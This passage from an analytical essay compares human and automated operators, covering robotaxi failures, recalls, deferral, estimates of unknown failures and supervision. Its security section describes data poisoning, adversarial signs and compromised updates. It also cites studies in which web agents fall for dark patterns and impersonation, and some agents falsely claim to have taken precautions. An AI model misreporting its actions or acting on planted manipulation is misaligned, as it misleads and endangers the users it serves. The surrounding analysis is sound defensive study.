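| Ask a remote worker | The car recognises 90 of the 100 floods, and the worker makes nine harmful mistakes | 41 |

Fixing the software can make the machine worse elsewhere, even when a fix looks like the best option. On ordinary roads the machine fails three times per million trips. If the new software raised that to five, it would cause 20 more failures over ten million ordinary trips, which is more than the 19 it prevented on flooded roads.

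Exclusion is quick and works even if nobody understands the fault, but people then have to make the excluded trips, and on ordinary roads they fail more often than the machine does. If the company cannot predict floods precisely and has to exclude all heavy rain, the exclusion still reduces total failures as long as it covers less than about 11% of trips. Above that share, the extra human failures outnumber the 19 failures that the exclusion prevents.

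Detection can also cause harm through false alarms. If the car wrongly detects a flood once in 1,000 trips, it will make 10,000 needless stops. If one in 1,000 of those stops injures someone, the total rises from 35 to 45. If one in 500 does, the total rises to 55, and the company would have done better to leave the car unchanged.

Accepting the risk is reasonable when every remedy would cause more harm than it prevents, or would cost far more than the harm justifies. If the risk is that a car drives badly in rain, disclosing it lets passengers decide whether to ride in the rain, but gives pedestrians no such choice. A regulator should also ask whether the failures harm a group that was safer with human operators, a problem called risk transfer.

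Deployment is therefore justified in this example, but leaving the machine's problem with flooded roads unaddressed is not, because several cheap remedies are available. Whether deployment is justified also depends on how often roads flood. If 890 trips in 10 million met a flood instead of 100, the machine would no longer have any advantage over human drivers. A developer that accepts a weakness because it rarely matters therefore needs to keep checking how often it comes up.

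### Deferral and the cost of asking a person

Sending uncertain cases to a person is known as deferral. The machine completes its work and states how confident it is, and a person reviews any case in which the confidence is below a threshold. The reliability of the machine and reviewers together is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the machine handles alone, a is its success rate on those cases, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest.

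*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review 16 AI systems would need in a medical auditing task. The systems read patients' records and answered questions in 750 cases, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to check, with 95% confidence, whether the system and its reviewers would meet a reliability target. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right, but no people reviewed them.

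GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five confidence levels across all its cases and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

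The formula shows why higher targets soon take a lot of resources to meet. These figures combine the accuracy Chatrath and colleagues measured in the first half of the cases with their assumption about reviewers.

| Cases that people review | Reliability with Sonnet 5 | Reliability with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| The half with the lowest confidence | 86.9% | 84.6% |
| All | 90% | 90% |

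With Sonnet 5, reviewing the first half of the cases adds about 14 percentage points, and the other half adds only three. The machine hands over its most doubtful answers first, so most of the later ones are already right.

At a target of 85%, all 16 systems had to send more than 90% of their cases to a person, partly because of how the thresholds were set. To allow for chance, the researchers chose thresholds that beat the target by five points in the first half of the cases, so a target of 85% meant aiming for 90%, the most that their imaginary reviewers could achieve. Better reviewers or a smaller margin would reduce the share of cases sent to people, but that share would still rise steeply with the target. A hospital that wanted high reliability might therefore save much less labour than it would expect from the system's accuracy alone.

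Deferral also depends on the system detecting when it is likely to handle a situation badly. Some of the Gemini systems stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, and no confidence threshold can pick out the mistakes among those. Deferral therefore works fairly well for known edge cases, which engineers can design the system to recognise, but poorly for unknown hazards.

### When the person or the fallback fails

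On the road, a person asked to help an autonomous vehicle may have only seconds to answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car detected a difficult situation and requested help, as its designers intended. A remote worker in Michigan was asked whether this was a school bus with active signals and wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past while children were boarding.

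Remote workers can also receive too many requests at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals across large parts of the city. Waymo said its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that the power cut caused a surge of these requests. Cars waited in the road and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service in the city and later said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

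Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose that 1,000 cars each send the staff one question every 100 minutes, or ten questions a minute altogether, and that the staff can answer 30 a minute. If a power cut makes every car send a question every ten minutes, 100 questions arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 70 a minute. Staffing for an average day is therefore not enough. The company needs either many more people on call or cars with a fallback that works without them.

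Fallbacks can cause harm too. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. According to a recall filing with NHTSA, Cruise's software responded to a collision by either pulling the car out of traffic or keeping it where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise said that the car misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact, then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging the woman.

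Pulling over is a sensible fallback because it is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but it is disastrous when someone is under the car. Developers therefore need to search for edge cases in the fallback as well as in normal driving. A car that cannot tell where a pedestrian has gone after a collision should stay still.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Recalling 950 Driverless Cars After Pedestrian Dragged in Crash* (2023) reports that the company then halted operations nationwide. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* dates the pause to 26 October. Cruise filed a recall covering 950 vehicles on 7 November, according to NHTSA. Stopping the whole fleet was blunt but reasonable while nobody knew how often the software might repeat the mistake.

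### The school bus recall

Waymo's response to its school bus problem was more limited. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The hazard came from combining the new software with a feature that had been harmless before.

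Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. During that time its cars received 12 citations for the behaviour. Eight weeks from the first known case to the completed fix is probably quick for a change that needs careful testing, but it is a long time to leave children who cross in front of a bus every day at risk.

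Waymo could have stopped driving during school travel times in those weeks. Austin's school district asked it to stop while pupils were travelling to and from school, and Topka, a federal official, asked the company on 24 November whether it had done so (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined the district's request because it thought its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

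There is an argument for Waymo's refusal. Its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. If people had driven a tenth of those miles instead for eight weeks, Waymo's own crash rates imply about five more injury crashes. But that calculation assumes a ban in every city. A ban in Austin alone would have led to far fewer extra crashes, and avoiding only the streets with school bus stops at those times would have led to fewer still.

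The case for at least a narrow exclusion became stronger when the fix proved incomplete. Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, and the incident with the remote worker followed in January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the company said it had finished the update. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo replied that it has received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the violation, and American schools were closed for the summer during part of that period.

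A software recall does not bring cars back to a workshop, and Waymo had already updated every affected car by the time it filed its recall. The filing was still useful because it publicly recorded the cause and the promised remedy, which gave the regulator specific claims to check a year later.

### The rules that followed

Texas can now impose the kind of restriction that Austin's schools could only request. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senate Bill 2807 took effect in late May 2026. Operators of autonomous vehicles need authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict, suspend or revoke it if they break the rules. The power to restrict is probably the most useful, because it lets the state deal with one situation the vehicles handle badly without returning all the safer trips to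 human drivers.

The Texas rules also require emergency response plans, after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Emergency scenes are difficult for a driverless car because the normal rules stop applying. A firefighter may wave traffic on to the wrong side of the road or lay a hose across it, and a car that stops to wait for advice may block an ambulance.

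California's SB 1246 addresses the same problem and, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), allows fines of up to $10,000 when a company's vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. Half an hour is too long for someone in cardiac arrest, so the fine would miss many of the delays that matter most. The law's requirements for remote drivers and local support staff, which begin in 2028, look more valuable because they should get the car moved.

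Federal rules are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would define "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles, with tests to measure them, and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Morrison had also told companies to stop their cars from interfering with first responders. In another example of exclusion from the article, Waymo suspended freeway trips and recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

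Morrison wants standards that let a manufacturer know with certainty whether its vehicle complies. That is a good aim for known hazards, since a test track can easily include a school bus or a dead traffic signal. But a fixed set of tests will not reveal a hazard nobody thought to include. It may also miss a fault introduced by a later update, as Waymo's was, unless companies have to repeat the tests after important changes.

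### Does knowing about a failure increase the duty to prevent it?

A company has less excuse for a failure it knew about than for one it did not expect. In a negligence case, an engineer's report that the system handles flooded roads badly would establish that the company could have foreseen the harm. American courts can also award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregards a danger. In the EU, a manufacturer that knew of a defect could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered it.

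A company that knows about a failure doesn't have an unlimited duty to prevent it, because the cost of prevention still matters. Suppose each failure in the flooded road example costs $500,000 and each trip earns $20. Excluding only the 100 flooded trips would give up $2,000 in fares to prevent 19 failures that cost $9.5 million, so a company that refused to exclude them would have almost no defence. If it could avoid the floods only by excluding a million trips, it would lose $20 million in fares and, after counting the extra failures by human operators, prevent only about two injuries. Continuing the trips with a clear warning would then be defensible.

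If companies were liable only for problems they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for them. A developer might not examine near misses, or might keep its engineers from writing problems down. Negligence law partly addresses this by also covering what a company should have known, and ISO 21448 helps define what that includes. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that, before releasing cars, developers must set up a process for monitoring them in use, and that highly automated cars may need recorders to capture the scenes that triggered an emergency reaction. A company that skipped this work should be treated as if it knew what the work would have revealed.

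Defenders of autonomous systems can reply that people have known weaknesses too. Human drivers get tired, drink and look at their phones, and society still lets them drive. In the Austin incident, five human drivers passed the same school bus. It would be odd to ban a machine for failing in one situation while tolerating people who fail in many.

This is a good argument against demanding that a machine equal people in every situation, because hardly any machine could, but a much weaker one for leaving a known fault alone. Society uses similar remedies for human weaknesses, such as banning drunk driving, limiting lorry drivers' hours and, in many places, keeping new drivers off the road late at night. These measures work imperfectly because nobody can update every human driver at once. A company can update its whole fleet in a couple of weeks, so it is fair to expect more of it. Waymo's safety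 board seems to have accepted something like this in December 2025, when it considered how often human drivers improperly pass school buses and still decided on a recall, according to the recall report filed with NHTSA.

### Estimating the cases that nobody has found

The known failures can also help a developer estimate how many unknown ones remain. There are probably many more to find if engineers keep discovering new kinds of failure, while the search is probably closer to complete if the same few kinds keep recurring.

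The Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, turns this into a number. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine learning. If a developer has collected n observations and f₁ kinds of case have appeared exactly once, the probability that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before is approximately

f₁ ÷ n

If one past observation were set aside at random, it would look new compared with the rest only if its kind had appeared exactly once in the data. This is true for a share f₁ ÷ n of the observations, so the next observation should be new about as often.

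The machine described earlier failed 50 times in 10 million trips, with 20 of those failures on flooded roads. Suppose engineers sort the other 30 failures by cause and find 12 causes that each produced only one. The chance that the next failure will have an entirely new cause is then about 12 in 50, or 24%, and the estimated rate of failures from unknown causes is 12 per 10 million trips. So even if the engineers fixed every known cause perfectly, they should expect about 12 failures over the next 10 million trips. That is far fewer than the 200 that people would cause, and it gives a regulator an estimate of the risk that no list of edge cases can include.

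The answer depends on how finely the engineers sort the cases. Pal and colleagues analysed data from wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking. They divided 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which gave 78 categories. With a still finer division, about 95% of what the sensors would encounter fell into categories with fewer than five examples. They found about the same share in records of 275 hospital admissions. Such figures could alarm a buyer unnecessarily, because with fine enough categories every case is unique and the method would put the chance of a new one at 100%. A company could also make the risk look too small by putting every strange event into one category called "unusual object". The categories should separate cases that need different responses from the machine, and they should be set before counting begins.

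Like the mileage tests, Good–Turing assumes independent observations and an unchanged system. A power cut that stops 200 cars should therefore count as one observation, and an estimate made before a software update may be too low after it. The method also does not measure severity. In an unknown case, a car might wait too long at a junction or drag a pedestrian.

Betschinske and colleagues note that the monitoring ISO 21448 requires after release can include checking whether the developer's estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. If a developer predicted 12 failures from new causes in 10 million trips and has seen 15 in the first two million, it has good reason to reduce the operating domain even before it knows what the failures have in common.

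## Is an automated operator harder to compromise than a human one?

Crash records are little help in judging how easily someone could compromise an automated car. A company can estimate how often its cars will meet a flooded road, because floods happen by chance, but an attacker chooses the time and place. Once someone discovers a sign that the cars misread, a situation that used to arise once in ten million trips can arise at every junction in a city on the same afternoon. Crash records are not much better for judging how easily a human driver could be corrupted, since few drivers have ever been offered a bribe.

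A regulator can still ask the same questions about human and automated operators: who would attack, what access the attackers would have, how likely they are to succeed in a given year, how many vehicles or patients one successful attack would affect, how soon someone would notice, and how control would be regained.

### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight.

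The aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit. Within half a minute, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, the lowest altitude it would accept. An air traffic controller called three minutes later and got no answer. The captain buzzed to be let back in, then people outside the cockpit knocked, called over the interphone and struck the door violently. The aircraft hit a mountain about ten minutes after the descent began.

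Others noticed quickly but could do nothing. The captain could not get through the cockpit door, which was of the reinforced kind that airlines installed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to stop hijackers.

Several doctors had known much earlier that something was wrong with the co-pilot. He had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and a relapse would have invalidated his medical certificate. He passed his last examination in July 2014 and began to show symptoms in December. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. None of his doctors told the aviation authorities. Under German law, doctors who broke confidentiality faced up to a year in prison, and there was no clear guidance on when public safety came first.

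The co-pilot was on sick leave on the day of the crash and hadn't passed on all his sick notes to the airline. He probably feared losing his licence, and he had no insurance against the resulting loss of income. The investigators concluded that he had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, so "malice" is a poor word for what happened. But he was an insider with full authority who acted against his duty, and the main safeguard between medical examinations relied on him to report his own illness.

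### Bribes, threats and lies

Outsiders can also compromise human operators. A smuggler can bribe a lorry driver, a gang can threaten a pharmacist's family, and a caller can pose as a dispatcher and send an honest driver to the wrong place. There seems to be no reliable yearly rate for any of these among drivers, pilots or doctors. Both sides of a successful bribe have reason to hide it, so even a thorough count of bribes would probably be too low.

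Researchers know more about deception. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites controlled simulations in which 9% to 20% of people fell for phishing, where an impostor's message tricks the reader into giving away information or access. These percentages are for people who received a test message, so they can't be used as a person's yearly chance of being compromised.

Human operators may also be getting easier to compromise. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a small experiment on scams that begin with an online friendship, participants complied with an AI partner's request 46% of the time, significantly more often than with a human partner's. If so, comparing a new machine with old figures for human gullibility would make the machine look worse relative to humans than it is.

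### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed they could take over a Jeep from miles away while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. According to NHTSA, software flaws in the vehicles' radios could have let outsiders manipulate their control systems.

Fiat Chrysler said it had repaired the network by 23 July, the day of the recall, so this attack no longer worked, according to *FCA Recalls 1.4 Million Cars Over Hacking*. The company also said nobody had ever unlawfully hacked one of its vehicles remotely in the real world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*.

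| | Germanwings co-pilot | Jeep flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An employee with a mental disorder | Researchers testing the car |
| Access | Sole control of a locked cockpit | A remote connection through the radio |
| Yearly chance | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reach | One aircraft | Up to 1.4 million vehicles |
| Time to notice | About three minutes | Before any known criminal attack |
| Recovery | None | A network repair, then new software |

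The Jeep flaw had a far greater reach, but the company could also block the attack for every vehicle at once.

The Jeep also had a human driver. The driver of a modern connected car can be bribed or deceived, and an intruder may also be able to take over the car. Much of the danger from hackers comes from the car's connections and exists whether a person or software is driving, so a driverless taxi should be compared with a person driving a car of the same age. But removing the human driver adds to the danger, because the software then makes every decision and there may be nobody on board who can brake.

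### Other ways to attack a machine

Robotaxis have more entry points for attackers than ordinary cars. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026) lists dozens of connected control units, cloud services, satellite positioning, cameras, radar and AI models. A false signal might cause a car to register the wrong street or an obstacle that isn't there. Designers can reduce this danger by having the car compare readings from several kinds of sensor, since an attacker would then have to falsify them all consistently.

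An attacker can deceive an automated car without hacking it by altering objects on the road. Researchers have shown that a few stickers can make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A person would hardly notice the stickers, although stealing the sign could fool human drivers too. One altered sign affects only the traffic that passes it, but every car with the same software may make the same mistake there.

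A corrupted software update could reach much further. In 2020, the American company SolarWinds disclosed that intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to its network software, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. Someone who can alter a system's training data may also be able to train it to misbehave only in rare circumstances, which ordinary testing would probably miss.

Attackers can disrupt an autonomous car without touching its software. The San Francisco prankster got 50 Waymos ordered to the same street. A Waymo burned during a protest in Los Angeles in June 2025, as a photograph in Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026) shows. In San Francisco, people hostile to AI attacked Waymos with passengers inside, and the cars' cautious software kept them from driving away, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During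 Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026). A human driver might have escaped, but a car programmed to push through a crowd would eventually injure someone who had only stepped into the road.

The companies' remote workers can be deceived, bribed or threatened like anyone else. Waymo's chief safety officer confirmed at a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of them work in the Philippines (SecureWorld, *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*, 2026). Senator Ed Markey warned that hostile groups might seize an overseas office and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (Futurism, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, 2026). That probably overstates what the workers can do, since they mostly answer requests for guidance from the cars. But one wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin, and a bribed worker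 could give wrong answers to many cars.

A single fault can disable many automated vehicles at once. In Wuhan, more than 100 of Baidu's 1,000 or more robotaxis failed at the same time, according to The Next Web (2026). Early reports gave no sign of an attack, and the cause was still under investigation. An intruder may, however, be able to trigger this kind of common-cause failure deliberately.

### When people and AI agents face the same tricks

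A few recent experiments have tried the same deceptions on people and on AI agents, here meaning language models that use a web browser on someone's behalf. Most of these experiments used "dark patterns", website designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, such as a preselected expensive delivery option.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) found that agents were much easier than people to manipulate with tricks on websites. On 600 tasks they built, the tricks worked on people 31% of the time and on six agents between 60% and 79% of the time. On 100 tasks from real websites, the figures were 33% for people and 55% to 71% for agents. Every agent completed at least 98% of the built tasks when the tricks were removed, so difficulty using websites does not explain the results. False signs of popularity, such as invented reviews, worked on people 18% of the time and on every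 agent at least 60% of the time. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer tended to be more susceptible.

*SusBench* (2025) inserted tricks into 55 live websites and found hardly any difference between how often people and AI agents avoided them. The 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of the tricks, and five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The sample was too small to show that people and agents are equally hard to fool. The participants were also young, well-educated and frequent online shoppers, so they may have been harder to fool than most people.

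People fell for about a third of the tricks in both studies, so the results differ mainly for agents. Cuvin and colleagues used an agent's attempts to make the tasks they built harder, which may have favoured tricks that work on agents. That can't fully explain the difference, because agents did almost as badly on the real websites. The software around the model matters too. In *SusBench*, agents that could read a page's code closed nearly all the pop-up advertisements, while two that saw only screenshots fell for about a third of them.

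Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that people and agents often fail on the same tricks for different reasons. People skim and click out of habit. An agent may notice the trick and carry on because dealing with it is not part of the task. One agent noticed a duplicate item in its shopping cart and paid for it anyway, whereas 70% of the people who faced that trick corrected the order. In another part of the study, 22 people supervised recordings of an agent. Compared with people working alone, the supervised agent avoided ten of the 16 tricks more often, four equally often and two less often. But the supervisors noticed fewer tricks because they watched the agent instead of the rest of the page.

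An attacker who can hold a conversation is a more serious test. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI agents simulated bank accounts and passwords, then had another AI impersonate people the user might trust. On the Chinese tasks, the attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3% of the time against the weakest model. Safety instructions reduced the rate for GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, or one task in 160. With the same instructions, the rate was 45% when the attacker also inserted hostile instructions aimed at the model. Some agents also falsely claimed to have taken precautions, such as calling the police.

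He and colleagues had no human group, so their results can't show whether a bank clerk would do better. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* compares the human phishing rate of 9–20% with a failure rate of more than 97% for email agents, but the agents' rate comes from a different test, in which researchers deliberately looked for the worst settings. The result still suggests that one bad setting can weaken every copy of an agent.

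None of these experiments involved driving, flying or prescribing. Prescribing would be the easiest to test, because patients can lie to a doctor or a machine in the same words. Researchers could send the same actors, with the same false stories, to an AI such as Doctronic's and to a group of doctors, then count the unsafe prescriptions each wrote.

### A thousand drivers or one shared system

The number of vehicles an attack affects can matter more than its chance of success. If a company has 1,000 drivers, each with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of being compromised, it should expect 0.1 incidents a year. If each compromised driver causes one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 units a year. The company then replaces the drivers with 1,000 vehicles that share one system, which has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of being compromised. Incidents become a hundred times rarer, at 0.001 a year,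 but each one compromises all 1,000 vehicles. If each compromised vehicle also causes one unit of harm, the expected harm is 1 unit a year, ten times as much as before.

The general formula is

E = r × m × f

where E is the expected harm per year, r is the number of successful attacks per year, m is the number of vehicles each attack reaches, and f is the average harm per vehicle before someone regains control.

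If one attack reaches the whole fleet and f is the same for people and machines, the size of the fleet cancels out. The machines then cause less expected harm only if the entire shared system is harder to compromise than a single driver. This is hard to achieve, because an attacker will spend far more effort on compromising 1,000 vehicles than on compromising one.

The company could divide the fleet into ten isolated groups of 100, each with its own servers and digital keys. How much this helps depends on what limits the attackers.

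| Arrangement | Successful attacks a year | Vehicles per attack | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drivers | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One shared system | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Ten groups, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Ten groups, with a 1-in-1,000 chance in total | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |

If every group is as easy to attack as the old shared system was, there are ten times as many successful attacks and the expected harm stays the same, but losing all 1,000 vehicles at once becomes extremely unlikely. If attackers can manage only as many successful attacks as before, the expected harm falls by 90% and matches that of the drivers. Both results assume that the groups are isolated from each other, and separate keys do little to isolate them if all ten run the same faulty code and an attacker can reach every one.

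Fast detection has a similar effect. If the company could stop an attack on the shared system after it had harmed a tenth of the vehicles, the expected harm would again fall to 0.1.

The example simplifies in one way that favours human operators and in another that favours automated ones. Many human operators can also be compromised at the same time. The hijackers of 11 September took four aircraft in one morning, and a false message from a dispatcher could mislead 100 drivers. On the other hand, a thousand crashes at once are probably more than a thousand times as bad as one, because hospitals would run out of beds and the liable company might run out of money.

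A machine that is easier to compromise than a human might still be safer overall if it prevents enough ordinary crashes. The transport engineer Kara Kockelman takes roughly this view in an interview with 林 (2026), *無人計程車最大風險是駭客 專家：仍比人類開車安全*. She calls hacking the greatest risk of self-driving cars but considers them generally safer than human drivers. At the rates Waymo reports, 1,000 taxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would have about 34 injury crashes, compared with about 189 for human drivers. A fleet-wide attack that caused one injury crash per vehicle would outweigh that benefit only if its yearly chance exceeded about 15%, or about 1.5% if it did ten times as much harm per vehicle.

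Nobody knows the real chance of a compromise. By the rule of three, a company would need 3,000 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance for its shared system was below 1 in 1,000. For human drivers, observing 30,000 people for one year without a compromise would be enough to show a yearly rate below 1 in 10,000, provided that every compromise was detected. A past without incidents is also weaker evidence about future attacks than about future floods, because attackers learn and may be waiting for a larger fleet.

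Attackers and defenders can both find software flaws faster with AI, which makes old estimates of how hard a system is to compromise even less reliable. A developer has full access to its own code and can search it before release, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the developer has missed or not yet repaired. Faster searching probably helps a taxi company that can update its cars within days more than a hospital that keeps the same equipment for ten years.

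### Vetting, signatures and locked doors

Many defences for machines resemble older ones for people. Employers vet people before trusting them, and a car can use digital signatures to reject software that did not come from its manufacturer. Both kinds of check can be out of date or incomplete. The Germanwings co-pilot had passed his medical examination eight months before the crash. The SolarWinds update carried a genuine signature because the intruders had inserted their code before the company signed it. But software can be checked more often, since a car can check its software every time it starts, while an airline cannot examine a pilot's mental health before every flight.

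After the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. BEA, the French accident investigator, thought this would make a suicide harder but not impossible. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew an aircraft into the ground and killed 44 people while the co-pilot was in the cockpit. The practice also lets another person who might be dangerous into the cockpit, and German pilots' and cabin crew unions suggested that airlines could drop it.

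A two-person rule should work better for software updates than for human operators. The company can require two employees to approve each update, and they have days to examine it, whereas operators may have only minutes to struggle over the controls. However, both employees may approve code that neither fully understands.

Separated networks in a car serve the same purpose as a cockpit door. They should stop an intruder who gets into the radio from reaching the brakes. But BEA wrote that "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." Its investigators considered designs that would let crew open the door from outside, including fingerprint locks, but recommended none because they would weaken the protection against hijackers or add cost for little benefit.

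Manual overrides involve the same trade-off. A control that let ground staff fly an airliner might have saved the Germanwings passengers, but it would also give an intruder a possible way into every aircraft that had it. A stop button in a taxi is easier to justify because it affects only one vehicle and stopping is usually safe. A hostile passenger could misuse it on a motorway, but could do much the same by grabbing the wheel from a human driver.

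Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on what it reveals. Air traffic controllers suspected a problem with the Germanwings flight while it was still at 30,000 feet, but they had no way to stop it. A fleet operator can order its cars to stop, but an intruder who could send that order could block traffic across a city. The operator may also lose contact with the cars. The San Francisco power cut took down the mobile network too, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). This is another reason to give cars a fallback that works without remote staff.

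### What the security rules require

UN Regulation 155 makes cyber security a condition of approving a new type of vehicle. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks and show that each vehicle type is protected, according to *UN R155 compliance* by VicOne, which sells vehicle security products. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, only manufacturers can obtain the approval, but they must also show that they manage risks from their suppliers. Supplier risks matter because one supplier's faulty part may end up in several companies' cars.

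ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard, explains how to do much of this work. Engineers list what an attacker might want to control, work out how they could reach it, and rate how feasible each attack is and how much harm it would do. They then decide whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it. The ratings are usually categories such as "high" and "low", so a regulator can't use them directly in the calculation for 1,000 drivers.

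In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A company seeking authorisation from the FDA must plan how to find and fix flaws after the sale, give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, provide updates, and list the device's software components. The list lets a hospital check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects its equipment. These duties apply when a company seeks authorisation, so they may do little for a prescribing service that the FDA has chosen not to regulate.

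None of the three requires comparing the machine with the person it replaces. This is sensible for most products, because an ordinary car or infusion pump does not replace its operator. A regulator deciding whether to remove the driver would have to request the comparison separately. The most useful figure to demand is probably the largest number of vehicles or patients that one stolen key, bribed employee or bad update could affect. Engineers can work that out from the design and test it without guessing how often attackers will succeed.

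## When should a human stay in charge even if the machine passes?

People are much worse at watching a reliable machine than at operating one. A regulator who is still uneasy about a machine that has met all four criteria might ask for a person to supervise it, as a compromise between a human operator and an autonomous system. That compromise is less safe than it looks, because it gives the person the job they do worse.

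### The ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave the operator to handle whatever they could not automate, which is often the hardest part. As the automation improves, more depends on the operator in the rare moments when it fails.

Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect the operator to do badly in those moments. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. Skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years only watching may be a beginner again when the alarm sounds. If the computer makes the decisions because it is faster and can weigh more information, the operator has no way to check them as they are made.

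In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and co-authors applied these ideas to machine learning and called the difficulty "the control problem". They worried most about misplaced trust. Research in aviation, shipping, driving and industry suggests that people watch a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable. Both experts and novices do this, and training does little to prevent it. The most dangerous machine to supervise is therefore one that nearly always works, because people stay alert when a machine is obviously unreliable.

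Some invented figures show how a better machine can lead to more harm.

| Machine | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Good | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Excellent | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Zerilli and his co-authors concluded that high-stakes decisions should generally be left to people unless the machine is significantly better than they are. They allowed some exceptions. An openly imperfect tool can be useful if it has information that its users lack, because the users will keep thinking for themselves. Designers can also divide a job, giving each part entirely to a person or to a very reliable machine. At a border, for example, automatic gates can check passports while officers search for drugs.

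Supervisors' inattention is a strong argument against supervision but a much weaker one against replacement. Suppose a person working alone makes six errors in 10,000 decisions, a good machine with a bored supervisor makes more, and an excellent machine with nobody watching makes fewer. A machine that has matched human operators without supervision doesn't need an attentive supervisor to stay as good as they are.

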